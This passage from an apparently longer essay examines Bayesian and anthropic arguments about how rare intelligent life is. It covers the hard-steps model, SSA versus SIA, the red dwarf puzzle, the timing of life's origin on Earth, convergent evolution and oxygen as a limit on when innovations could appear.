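| A million times the gaps | 2 × 10^−17 | 0.9 | 2 × 10^−17 |

Once we correct for observation selection effects, the dates are overwhelming evidence against very fast transitions, but they barely help us distinguish a 72 per cent chance that intelligence evolves from a chance of 2 in 10^17.

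The correction is appropriate under SSA with a reference class of civilisations. Under SIA, we also multiply by the number of civilisations, which is proportional to F(L). This cancels the correction and leaves the last column, where very slow transitions are as improbable as very fast ones. SIA therefore favours the case that Carter dismissed as a coincidence. If intelligence depended on one chance event that took 4.4 billion years, someone using SIA and a log-uniform prior should be about 90 per cent confident that the average wait is below 44 billion years, which would put p above roughly 12 per cent.

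Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would undermine their conclusion. They set SIA aside because they find its other consequences, such as those for the size of the universe, very counterintuitive.

### What the dates show and what the prior adds

The next table gives Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' main results. Each cell shows the probability that p is above the stated threshold, before and after they account for the dates.

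| Transitions | p above 1% | p above 10^−12 | p above 10^−24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 0.42 → 0.026 | 0.66 → 0.25 | 0.94 → 0.68 |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 0.27 → 0.0022 | 0.51 → 0.059 | 0.84 → 0.30 |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 0.18 → 0.0003 | 0.39 → 0.014 | 0.71 → 0.11 |

With three transitions, the probability assigned to a better than 1 per cent chance of success falls from 0.27 to 0.0022. The paper concludes that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and that humanity may be alone in the observable universe.

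However, the thresholds appear to be mislabelled. Even if two transitions both had the longest average wait the prior allows, their chance of success would be about 10^−19. Yet the table implies that 6 per cent of the prior weight for two transitions lies below 10^−24. The prior figures match the stated assumptions if the thresholds are really e^−2, e^−12 and e^−24, which suggests a confusion between natural and base-10 logarithms. The first column would then cover values of p above 14 per cent, and the last would cover values above about 4 in 10^11.

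Correcting this mostly preserves the first result. With three transitions, the weight on a chance above 1 per cent is still well below one hundredth. But the weight on p below 10^−24 falls from 70 per cent to about 2 per cent, so on these assumptions the dates give much less support to the claim that we are alone in the observable universe.

The first column falls because the dates rule out most of the average waits below a billion years. These waits take up about 14 of the prior's 24 factors of ten and account for nearly all the initial weight on a high p. The remaining weight is spread over a narrow range of waits similar to the actual gaps and about ten factors of ten above that range. The dates hardly favour either part, so the upper part gets most of the weight simply because the prior gives it more factors of ten.

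Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address this by calculating how low the maximum average wait would have to be to reverse their result. The table gives their figures in billions of years.

| Transitions | For 10% of the weight to be on p above 10% | For 50% of the weight to be on p above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,300 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |

The same confusion of logarithms seems to affect these thresholds, so the true thresholds for a 10 per cent chance are probably somewhat less strict. Even so, anyone who concludes from this model that intelligence is likely must be confident in advance that no transition takes vastly longer than Earth has been habitable.

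They consider such confidence unreasonable because some transitions may have required a precise combination of rare events. If a transition needs one particular combination of 100 elements, each with two possible states, there are about 10^30 combinations to search. Natural selection can shorten such a search when intermediate stages are useful, but not at the origin of life.

The prior can also exaggerate how rare intelligence is. If they had raised the maximum average wait from 10^10 to 10^100 billion years, they would have concluded that p is almost certainly tiny, without any new evidence. They acknowledge that the fossil record fits long and extremely long waits equally well, so only the prior determines how much weight the extreme values get. If the transitions have constant rates and we accept the correction for selection, the dates show that intelligence doesn't usually evolve quickly.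 Whether it usually evolves slowly or almost never depends on what we know about the transitions themselves.

### Why we don't orbit a red dwarf

The hard-steps model also implies that intelligence should evolve mainly around long-lived stars, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. Red dwarfs, or M dwarfs, are small and dim, and make up about three-quarters of all stars. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a typical red dwarf a lifetime of a trillion years. If its planets stayed as suitable as Earth for 200 times as long as Earth does, each would be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to complete two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. If we are typical observers, it is surprising that we orbit the Sun, a larger, shorter-lived G-type star.

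Kipping (2021), in *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, named this puzzle after the red sun that most observers might be expected to see. He points out that if intelligence arises quickly and reliably on every suitable planet, red dwarfs gain no advantage from their long lives. This would make the puzzle less severe, but it would also make it harder to explain why we have found no other civilisations.

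Snyder-Beattie and colleagues keep the hard-steps assumption and predict that something makes red dwarf systems at least 10,000 times less hospitable than ours. Many red dwarfs produce violent flares, and a planet close enough to be warm may always keep the same side facing its star. Astronomers can test this prediction. Kipping (2025) writes in *Solar Hegemony* that observations of the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are inconclusive but consistent with the planets having no atmosphere.

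Most of the red dwarfs' advantage lies in the future. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so no planet has been habitable for a trillion years. With four hard steps, a planet that has been habitable for 13 billion years is about 30 times as likely to have produced intelligence as one with a window of 5.5 billion. Red dwarfs' planets may also become uninhabitable long before their stars die, for example because their geological activity stops. If that limits every window to 10 billion years, the advantage per planet with four hard steps falls from a factor of 1.6 billion to about 11. Since there are at least three times as many red dwarfs as Sun-like stars, we would still expect more than 30 observers around red dwarfs for each one around a star like ours.

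*Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparpu and Wolf, 2017) finds the puzzle much less serious. Its analysis suggests that our position is at most a slight statistical anomaly, of a kind that regularly occurs by chance. Kipping says that this approach had a normalisation problem, which he corrected in 2021.

His later paper uses as evidence the facts that we orbit a star with the mass of the Sun and that we live early in the period when stars shine, which should last about 10 trillion years. He simulates the birth and death of a million stars and assumes that observers need at least 3 billion years to appear. He also assumes that, after that, every suitable star is equally likely to have observers at any time until it or its planet dies. He then compares three explanations: that stars below some minimum mass never produce observers, that planets can host observers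 only for a limited time, and that our position is luck.

The evidence favours a minimum mass over luck by a factor of about 1,600. It also favours a minimum mass over limited windows alone by a factor of about 33, because limited windows help to explain why we are early but not why our star is so large. Kipping calculates with 95 per cent confidence that, if planets have a window of 10 billion years, stars below 0.34 solar masses don't produce observers. That would exclude about two-thirds of all stars.

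These results depend on treating ourselves as typical of all observers, including those who will live trillions of years from now. Brewer and colleagues analyse the same question with FIC and reach a more modest conclusion. If N_G observers live around G-type stars and N_M around M dwarfs, the likelihood of finding ourselves around a G-type star is proportional to

N_G / (N_G + N_M).

If M dwarfs have 10,000 times as many observers as Sun-like stars, the probability that we would find ourselves around a Sun-like star is about 1 in 10,000, so the fact that we do is strong evidence against that hypothesis. But if the two groups of observers are equally large, the probability is 1/2, only half what it would be if M dwarfs had no observers. The evidence therefore allows a substantial population around M dwarfs.

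They also argue that N_G and N_M should count individuals, not planets or civilisations. If civilisations around G-type stars have larger populations, more observers will live there even if most civilisations orbit M dwarfs. Our position would then be weak evidence about which stars produce intelligence more often.

When Brewer and colleagues include the present age of the universe, the likelihood depends on when observers live around G-type stars but not on when they live around M dwarfs. Observers around M dwarfs could therefore live mostly in the distant future, as long as they don't greatly outnumber observers around G-type stars. The present age is evidence about when they live only if we already think that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

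Under SIA, the puzzle disappears because observers around red dwarfs don't share our evidence. Adding any number of them makes no difference, so our position gives no reason to think that red dwarfs are hostile to life. Kipping recognises that a strong enough prior in favour of a universe with many more observers could cancel his factor of 1,600, but he regards such a prior as dogmatic and leaves the choice of priors to philosophers.

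For a follower of SSA, learning how habitable red dwarfs are would test the hard-steps model. If astronomers found that planets around red dwarfs commonly stay as hospitable as Earth for hundreds of billions of years, she would have to explain why she isn't on one of them, and the simplest explanation would be that intelligence doesn't require several hard steps.

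## What the early start of life shows

Our late arrival suggests that at least one step toward intelligence was slow, but not which one. Many scientists think it wasn't the origin of life, because life appeared soon after Earth cooled. In 2016, geologists reported finding 3.7-billion-year-old stromatolites, layered structures that microbes build, in Greenland. According to a commentary on the discovery, life is not "a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing". If abiogenesis were very improbable, we would expect it to have taken much longer.

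Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, explains how a selection effect could produce the same early date. Suppose that evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to intelligence, and that Earth's biosphere will collapse in 0.9 billion years. For intelligence to evolve in time, life had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago. The oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, so all observers on planets with Earth's history would find that life began between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago. A date of 3.7 billion years ago is near the middle of that range and would be unsurprising even if life began on only one such planet in a trillion.

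An early start is therefore evidence for easy abiogenesis only to the extent that life began earlier than it had to.

### The chance of winning a lottery

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life Is Common ...?*, made an early attempt to measure this evidence. Unlike Whitmire, they use only how quickly life began here, because they accept that we can't infer anything from the fact that it began. They compare Earth to a gambler picked at random from those who won a daily lottery within 12 days. If he won within the first three days, his chance of winning on any given day is probably not tiny. They estimate that abiogenesis took at most about 600 million years, and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that life begins on more than 13 per cent of suitable planets older than about a billion years.

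Let q be the chance that life begins within the time it took on Earth. Lineweaver and Davis get the 13 per cent figure by considering only planets where life began within twice that time. The share of these where it began at least as quickly as on Earth is

q / (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1 / (2 − q).

This is about 1/2 when q is tiny and 1 when q is 1, so the early start favours certain abiogenesis over nearly impossible abiogenesis by only 2 to 1. The confident conclusion comes from the prior, which gives equal weight to every value of q between 0 and 1. Before looking at any dates, someone with this prior is 95 per cent confident that life begins on more than 9.75 per cent of planets within the doubled period. The evidence raises that limit only to 13 per cent.

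Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, objects that this prior makes values of q between 0.49 and 0.51 as plausible as all values below 0.02 combined. He instead gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the average wait for abiogenesis. If life took 250 million years to appear, an average wait of about that length fits the date roughly six times as well as an extremely long one. But average waits above about 2 billion years all fit almost equally well. For example, an average wait of 10 billion years, which would put life on about a third of Earth-like planets within 4.3 billion years, fits hardly any better than one of 10^30 years.

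Flambaum (2002), in a *Comment* on the lottery argument, had already objected that life's rapid appearance tells us hardly anything about other planets. Lineweaver and Davis argue that the time needed to evolve observers explains why life didn't begin recently, but not why it began quickly. If life had begun a billion years later, we could have evolved a billion years later too. This requires Earth to still be habitable a billion years from now, so the argument fails if complex life has only 0.9 billion years left, but works if the longer recent estimates for plants are right.

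### How the prior can decide the result

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treat abiogenesis as an event with a constant chance per year. They assume that evolution needs some minimum time to produce observers, which sets a deadline for life to begin. If abiogenesis is fast, life nearly always begins as early as it did on Earth. If it is very slow, the planets that meet the deadline have start dates spread evenly over the time available. The likelihood ratio for fast over slow is therefore

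time available before the deadline ÷ longest time life can have taken on Earth.

In the optimistic case, life had 3 billion years to begin and took at most 0.2 billion, so the ratio of available time to maximum time taken is 15. In the conservative cases, life had 0.9 billion years and may have taken up to 0.8 billion, so the ratio is 1.1. A hypothetical case in which life took at most 10 million years gives a ratio of 300, but no direct evidence shows that life began that quickly.

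They then try three priors. The first gives equal weight to equal ranges of the rate of abiogenesis, the second to equal ranges of the average wait, and the third to every factor of ten in the rate. With the first, they conclude that abiogenesis is fast, and with the second that it is slow, but both conclusions are almost exactly what the priors implied before they used the data. The dates make a noticeable difference only with the third prior. Even then, in the optimistic case, there is a 12 per cent chance that life begins less than once per billion years on average, and the chance grows if the prior includes lower rates.

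### Fast abiogenesis against slow

Spiegel and Turner have to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020) treats that time as unknown in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*. In his model, life begins at one unknown rate and intelligence then evolves at another, and both events must happen within a habitable window of length T. He compares fast abiogenesis, where the average wait for life to begin is far shorter than the time before the first sign of life, to slow abiogenesis, where it is far longer.

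Let t be the time from the start of the window to the first sign of life. Life began at some point during that time, so the time intelligence took to evolve is also uncertain by t. Suppose that intelligence evolves very slowly. If abiogenesis is fast, life begins almost at once and intelligence is equally likely to appear at any point in the window, so the chance that its timing matches ours is t/T. If abiogenesis is slow too, the dates of the two events are like two random darts, and the chance that both match is 2t²/T². Dividing the first chance by the second gives the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis:

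T / (2t).

This formula holds if t is no longer than the time left before the window closes. Kipping uses T = 5.304 billion years, of which 4.404 billion have passed. The last column of the table assumes that fast and slow abiogenesis were equally probable beforehand.

| First sign of life | Billions of years ago | t (billion years) | Odds on fast abiogenesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
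| Stromatolites in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| Carbon isotopes in zircons | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 | 90% |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 | 93% |

By convention, statisticians call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence. Only the last date passes that threshold, but the probability it gives is just three percentage points higher than the one from the disputed carbon evidence.

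The last date comes from the 2024 study by Moody and colleagues, who used genes that had duplicated before the last universal common ancestor lived. Its descendants inherited both copies, so each branching of the tree of life appears in the history of both copies, and the researchers could use each dated fossil more than once. They infer that the ancestor had about 2,600 proteins and lived among other microbes, so life must be older.

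But no direct fossil evidence supports a date of 4.2 billion years, and Kipping warns that further study may overturn the date. The two ends of the date's 95 per cent range give odds of about 8 to 1 and 36 to 1. If we accept only the microfossils from about 3.5 billion years ago, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1.

### What "minimum odds" means

Kipping describes his results as minimum odds in two senses. One is that his formula assumes a very low value for the unknown rate at which intelligence evolves, which makes the selection effect as strong as it can be in his model. If intelligence evolved faster, more planets where life began late would have observers, so our early start would be better evidence that abiogenesis is fast.

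The odds also depend on how long Earth stays habitable. If it stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9 billion, the odds for the 4.2-billion-year date rise to about 15 to 1. They are lowest, at 11.3 to 1, if Earth stays habitable for only another 200 million years. Kipping also considers whether an unknown civilisation arose on Earth 350 million years ago, which would reduce the minimum to 10.4 to 1.

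The odds can still be lower if we change his model. He treats the evolution of intelligence as a single step, whereas the hard-steps model usually has several. If k hard steps follow the origin of life, the same calculation gives

T / ((k + 1)t).

With three such steps, the odds for the 4.2-billion-year date fall from 13:1 to 6.5:1, because life has to begin earlier when more slow steps must follow it.

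Kipping also assumes that life could have begun at any time in the window. Lineweaver and Davis suggest that the heat and chemical disturbance from large impacts may have helped life begin, in which case it would have had to begin while impacts were common. If abiogenesis was possible only in the first 500 million years, the odds based on the 4.2-billion-year date are only about 2.3 to 1. Kipping defends a constant rate by arguing that life itself caused much of the later change in Earth's environment. Life did change oxygen levels, but it didn't cause the decline in impacts.

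### Whether the latest analyses disagree

Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out pessimistic values for the rate of abiogenesis. This seems to contradict Kipping's claim of strong evidence that it is fast. Their likelihood for a rate λ, if life began at time t on one of N habitable planets, is proportional to

(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT)).

The first factor is the chance that life begins on at least one planet, and the second measures how well λ fits the date. As λ falls towards zero, the second factor approaches 1/T instead of zero. With 10^22 planets, the first factor stays close to 1 unless the average wait is more than about 10^22 billion years.

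With Kipping's T and the 4.2-billion-year date, this formula gives a best-fitting rate of about five per billion years. That rate fits the date about 9.6 times as well as an extremely low rate does, a ratio close to Kipping's 13. The figures differ because Kipping treats the date as the latest time life could have begun and models the evolution of intelligence separately. Brewer and colleagues also show that the likelihood from Brewer's 2008 paper is compatible with a simplified version of Kipping's. Brewer uses only the date of abiogenesis, whereas Kipping also uses the date of our arrival.

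The apparent conflict comes mainly from their priors and the questions they ask. Kipping asks whether the dates favour fast over slow abiogenesis, and his 13 to 1 is the final odds only for someone who started with even odds. Brewer and colleagues ask whether very low rates remain possible. Suppose someone uses Kipping's likelihood for the 4.2-billion-year date, assumes that intelligence evolves slowly, and gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the average wait for life, from a million years up to some maximum. The table shows how confident she should be that the average wait is less than a billion years.

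| Longest average wait (billion years) | Before using the dates | After using them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 50% | 90% |
| 10^22 | 12% | 59% |
| 10^100 | 3% | 24% |

The dates make fast abiogenesis much more probable in every row, but someone who begins with the widest range should still think it unlikely. The last row applies only if the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, since life would otherwise be unlikely to exist.

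Kipping calls his approach objective because the comparison between the two extremes doesn't depend on a prior over rates. When he needs a prior, he uses one that is symmetric between rare and common life, reasoning that nature is unlikely to be tuned so that about half of all planets succeed. But this prior gives only about a 1 in 1,600 chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in a million. Someone who thinks abiogenesis may require a very improbable chemical accident has no reason to accept a probability that low. Kipping considers a prior that gives far more weight to such low rates, but rejects it because its probabilities can't be made to sum to 1.

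These analyses also correct for selection as SSA requires, and SIA again cancels the correction. In the model of Brewer and colleagues, the likelihood is then proportional to λe^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which life starts and t is how long it took to start on Earth. If t is 0.5 billion years, the likelihood is about 700,000 times higher for a rate of two per billion years than for a rate of one per million billion years.

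For someone who uses SSA, a second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence than the early start of ours. Spiegel and Turner consider the case in which life also began independently on Mars within about 500 million years. We could have existed without life on Mars, so the probability of it beginning there needs no correction for selection, and it falls towards zero as the rate at which life originates does. If life began on average once per million billion years, the chance of it beginning on Mars in that time would be about one in two million.

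### From easy abiogenesis to intelligence

Even if life began quickly on Earth because abiogenesis is easy here, it may not be easy on most planets that look similar. Suppose that 1 per cent of them have some unknown chemical property that makes life almost certain, and that life begins on only one in a million of the rest. Nearly all the planets with life would then have that property and an early start, but life would almost never begin on the other 99 per cent. Kipping accepts that conditions like Earth's may be extremely rare, and so limits his conclusion to planets that have them.

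If life starts easily wherever conditions are similar enough to Earth's, that would remove one possible reason for p, the probability that intelligent life evolves, to be tiny. Raising the chance of life from one in a million to near certainty would make p a million times larger, but this might only take it from 10^−26 to 10^−20. Lineweaver and Davis see no conflict between their result and Carter's, since life could be common and intelligence rare.

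Kipping reaches a similar but weaker conclusion from the dates he uses for abiogenesis. He finds odds of about 3 to 2 favoring very slow evolution of intelligence over an average of all possible rates. He can confidently exclude only rates so high that intelligence would usually evolve in much less than a billion years.

In the hard-steps model, our late arrival suggests that there were roughly two to six hard steps, but doesn't show which transitions they were. If abiogenesis was easy, they all came later, during the evolution of complex cells, animals or intelligence itself.

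## What repeated and one-time innovations show

We might be able to tell which transitions were hard from the number of times each one happened, but not from their dates. Observers can exist only if every innovation they depend on evolved at least once on their planet, whether in their own ancestors or in other organisms. Their existence doesn't require any innovation to have evolved twice, so a second, independent origin is evidence that the innovation is easy to evolve. Biologists call the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages convergent evolution.

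In Shulman and Bostrom's example, finding echolocation on Earth favours the hypothesis that echolocation is common over the hypothesis that it is rare by 100 to 1, because observers can exist without it. The same reasoning applies to a trait's second origin, even if observers could not have existed without the first.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a transition that has an average wait of β and could have happened again during a period τ. If its rate is constant, the chance of at least one further origin is

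1 − e^(−τ/β).

As with a separate origin of life on Mars, this likelihood needs no correction for selection, and it falls to zero as β grows.

| Expected further origins (τ/β) | Chance of at least one | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10^−20 | 10^−20 | Practically 1 |

Finding a second origin favours the second row over the last by about 6 × 10^19 to 1, while finding none favours the last row over the second by only 2.7 to 1. A repeated innovation can therefore practically rule out an extremely hard step, but a one-time innovation is strong evidence only against steps so easy that we would expect several repeats. This evidence matters most to someone who follows SSA, since SIA already favours easy steps.

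### Eyes, bodies and brains

Some complicated traits have evolved many times. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led even Mayr to call them "not at all improbable". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 independent origins of multicellular life, and conclude that it can't be astronomically rare where its prerequisites exist.

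Intelligence comparable to ours has appeared only once, but several distant relatives of humans have evolved impressive abilities. The dates and abilities in the table come from Shulman and Bostrom.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 | Making tools, deceiving rivals to protect hidden food |
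| Elephants | About 100 | Tool use, sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses are the most informative case because their common ancestor with humans is the oldest. That ancestor was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Elephants are evidence about a much shorter stretch of evolution, since the ancestor they share with us was already a mammal.

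Shulman concludes that reaching this level of intelligence did not require a hard step much after the Cambrian, when many animal groups first appear as fossils. If the step from a worm's nervous system to complex learning were extremely improbable, we would expect it to have happened only among our own ancestors.

### What convergence leaves open

Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited nervous systems which, according to Shulman and Bostrom, evolved only once. Even if the chance of that happening on an Earth-like planet were one in 10^15, we would still find nervous systems in all three. A shared ancestor can also pass on useful features that are hard to notice. Eyes in different lineages look very different, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from their common ancestor. Some equally obscure feature of the worm-like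 ancestor may have been both essential for later intelligence and very unlikely to evolve. Convergence also can't show whether Earth's geology or orbit is unusually favourable, because all the known examples evolved on Earth.

An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution can't easily extend to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but don't adapt easily to other tasks. They add that an unsuitable kind of nervous system might evolve quickly on most planets and occupy the niches in which a better one could have emerged. Intelligence would then be rare, but the dates at which it evolved would look normal on the planets that had it, so this kind of bad luck would not show up in the hard-steps model.

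Researchers disagree about how large the remaining gap is between these animals and humans. Mills and colleagues cite a review that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without some precursor in other species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the view that human language is fundamentally different from animal communication, because we can combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases without limit. If that ability depended on a particular combination of genetic variants, none of them useful alone, its evolution could have been extremely improbable. The dates are consistent with one hard step here, but a second is unlikely. If there were four hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent.

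The absence of other species at our level is at most weak evidence against the view that intelligence evolves easily. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, however easily intelligence evolves. We have also existed for too short a time to expect a second case. If the animals now alive produced human-level intelligence once every 50 million years on average, the chance of it happening in the past 300,000 years would be 0.6 per cent.

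Neanderthals may have come close to human-level intelligence, and researchers debate whether modern humans caused their extinction. Even if Neanderthals did reach that level independently, this would show only that the last steps were easy, since they inherited most of their abilities from ancestors they shared with us.

### Our own lineage as a guide

Writing in Inference, Lineweaver extends the point about shared ancestors to complex multicellular bodies, eyes and wings, which evolved repeatedly but only within one branch of the eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells. He infers that the origin of complex cells brought adaptations that made all these traits possible. Hundreds of other major lineages have had billions of years to evolve complex cells, and none has. The repeated evolution of these traits within our branch is therefore no evidence that they would appear on another planet.

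He also objects to the list of transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use. Every lineage has its own transitions, and we choose the ones that led to us because we regard them as important. In his view, using their dates to estimate the odds elsewhere is like using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same change will happen on other planets.

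This objection weakens the timing argument, because intelligence might evolve elsewhere by a different route. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes existed, most observers would have taken one, so we should expect to find one in our own past. Their reply assumes that we are typical observers, and it doesn't exclude other routes that are about as hard as ours. If there were a thousand of those, p would be about a thousand times as high as an estimate based on our route alone.

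Lineweaver's count of unsuccessful lineages has the same weakness as Mayr's count of species, since a small chance per lineage can still give a large chance per planet. And even if the chance per lineage were one in 10^20, observers would still see one success. His argument does show that we can't use repeated innovations to estimate the difficulty of the earlier, one-time innovations they depend on.

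### Whether uniqueness shows improbability

In their 2025 reassessment of the hard-steps model, Mills and colleagues dispute many biologists' view that an innovation that appeared only once was improbable. They propose that none of the five transitions in the timetable was a hard step. Each might have happened more than once without leaving evidence, or the first success might have prevented later ones.

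The idea that evidence has disappeared comes largely from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij. In 2006, he found that innovations that seem unique were significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old. He also looked at groups of species that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a tooth-like structure that some sea snails use to catch prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out. When two origins happened close together in time or in closely related lineages, later genetic changes may also make them impossible to tell apart. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij concluded that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life.

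The single-celled amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how a second origin of an innovation could go unnoticed. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors took in a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and it now functions much like the chloroplasts in plants. Researchers know of three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If these three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second origin. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils more than 540 million years old may likewise be of organisms that resembled complex cells but came from separate fusions of microbes.

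If an innovation evolved in ten other lineages, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaving evidence we could recognise, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of finding none of them. An apparently unique innovation could therefore easily have had ten other origins. John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who proposed ten hard steps in 1986, argued that a trait built by many genes would rarely disappear without leaving traces in later generations. That may be true if the lineage has surviving descendants, but the argument doesn't apply if the whole lineage dies out.

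These arguments don't show that there were other origins. Vermeij's pattern would also appear if the earliest innovations were the hardest. *Paulinella* already had a complex cell when its ancestors took in the bacterium, so it is evidence that complex cells can acquire photosynthesis fairly easily, not that complex cells evolve easily.

### First arrivals that block later ones

Even an easy innovation might appear only once if the first organisms to have it use up the available resources. Darwin suggested in a letter that new living matter would now be eaten at once. Life may also have destroyed the conditions for its own origin by adding oxygen to the air.

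In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) test a version of this idea on the ability to get energy from light, which has evolved twice. One system uses chlorophyll and the other uses retinal, a pigment attached to a single small protein. They calculate how much energy each system produces at different light levels, using measurements from living organisms and a model of the resources the machinery requires. Chlorophyll systems extract more energy from each photon but need much larger proteins that take more resources to build. They perform better in dim light, while retinal systems perform better in bright light. The model predicts a crossover close to the light level above which retinal is more common in the ocean than expected.

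The two light-harvesting systems together cover the whole range of light, so Burnetti and colleagues argue that a third would start at a disadvantage and soon lose to one of them. If they are right, the absence of a third origin in billions of years is little evidence that light-harvesting is hard to evolve. However, the model shows only why a new system would fail to spread, and doesn't estimate how often new systems arise. Light-harvesting also evolved twice, so it isn't a one-time innovation.

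Competition may also explain the single origin of complex cells, but this is less clear. According to Mills and colleagues, Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle accept that similar cells may have existed and died out, but call it "ecologically naive" to suppose that our ancestors outcompeted them. If the first success always blocks later ones, an innovation will be unique whether it is easy or nearly impossible, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

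### Oxygen and our late arrival

If none of the steps was hard, we still need to explain why humans appeared so late. Carter could think of no reason for a long delay, but he treated the Earth as an unchanging setting for evolution. Mills and colleagues argue that each innovation appeared soon, in geological terms, after the environment became suitable for it. Their main example is oxygen. The table gives their estimates of how much oxygen each innovation requires, as a share of today's level, along with its date of appearance from the timetable.

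| Innovation | Oxygen required | Available since (billion years ago) | Appeared (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | About 2.2 | 1.8 to 1.7 |
| Animals | 0.1 to 1%, disputed | Disputed, but probably after 2.2 | 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | 0.42 to 0.40 | 0.0003 |

Judging by the oxygen level at the highest permanent settlements, people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88 per cent of today's level, so an industrial civilisation based on burning fuel would also have been impossible before then.

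If intelligence only became possible recently, that could explain our late arrival without any hard steps. If it takes 400 million years to evolve on average and became possible 400 million years ago, the chance that it would not have evolved before now is 37 per cent, compared with about 1 in 60,000 if it had been possible from the start. There is still a selection effect, since no one could observe the Earth before it was fit for observers, but this effect doesn't require intelligence to be improbable.

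The evidence is strongest for humans, although other intelligent animals might manage with less oxygen than people today. For animals in general, some estimates suggest there was enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Mills and colleagues cite an experiment in which clusters of yeast cells grew much larger with no oxygen or with 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27 per cent. Moderate oxygen levels might therefore have held back the evolution of larger bodies. But unlike yeast, the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like structures that could move oxygen-rich water past their cells.

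Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two transitions, because both happened before it built up. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen may not have been possible until the oceans cooled, since some chemical evidence puts them above 70°C, about the limit for the bacteria that perform it today. Many climate models give much lower temperatures. If they are right, the delay must have another cause, such as a lack of land and fresh water.

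### Whether a changing environment replaces hard steps

An environment that permits intelligence doesn't necessarily make it likely. Suppose the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will stay open for another 1.1 billion. Once we correct for selection, an average wait of 400 million years fits our arrival date only about 1.4 times as well as an average wait of a trillion years. If the window opened late, our late arrival is no longer evidence against fast evolution, but it also gives us almost no evidence against extremely slow evolution.

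Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found much the same when they let the rates change over time. In their most extreme version, land vertebrates can't evolve until oxygen rises 800 million years ago, and intelligence can't evolve until land vertebrates appear 340 million years ago. Fast rates become much more probable, but more than 60 per cent of the weight remains on rates that give intelligence a chance below 1 in 10^12. They probably confused logarithms here, as in their main results, because with two transitions their prior could put less than a third of its weight below 1 in 10^12. The true threshold is probably about 6 in a million. As before, the weight on very low chances comes mainly from the prior.

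They also argue that an alternative model must explain why complex cells, as well as intelligence, took so long to evolve. Mills and colleagues can answer that slow changes in the environment delayed both. But then we need to know why those changes took nearly as long as Earth stays habitable, which is a new form of Carter's question. If such changes usually take far longer, most planets become uninhabitable first, and ours is one of the rare exceptions.

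Mills and colleagues recognise this possibility and call such changes "geologic" hard steps. They argue that oxygen was bound to accumulate once photosynthesis began to produce it, whether that took 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. Models of Earth's chemistry also reproduce the later rise without any special trigger. However, the outcome may depend on a planet's size, composition and orbit. Oxygen might build up faster on some planets than it did on Earth, and too late or never on others. Nobody yet knows which is typical. Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, only offered a testable alternative.

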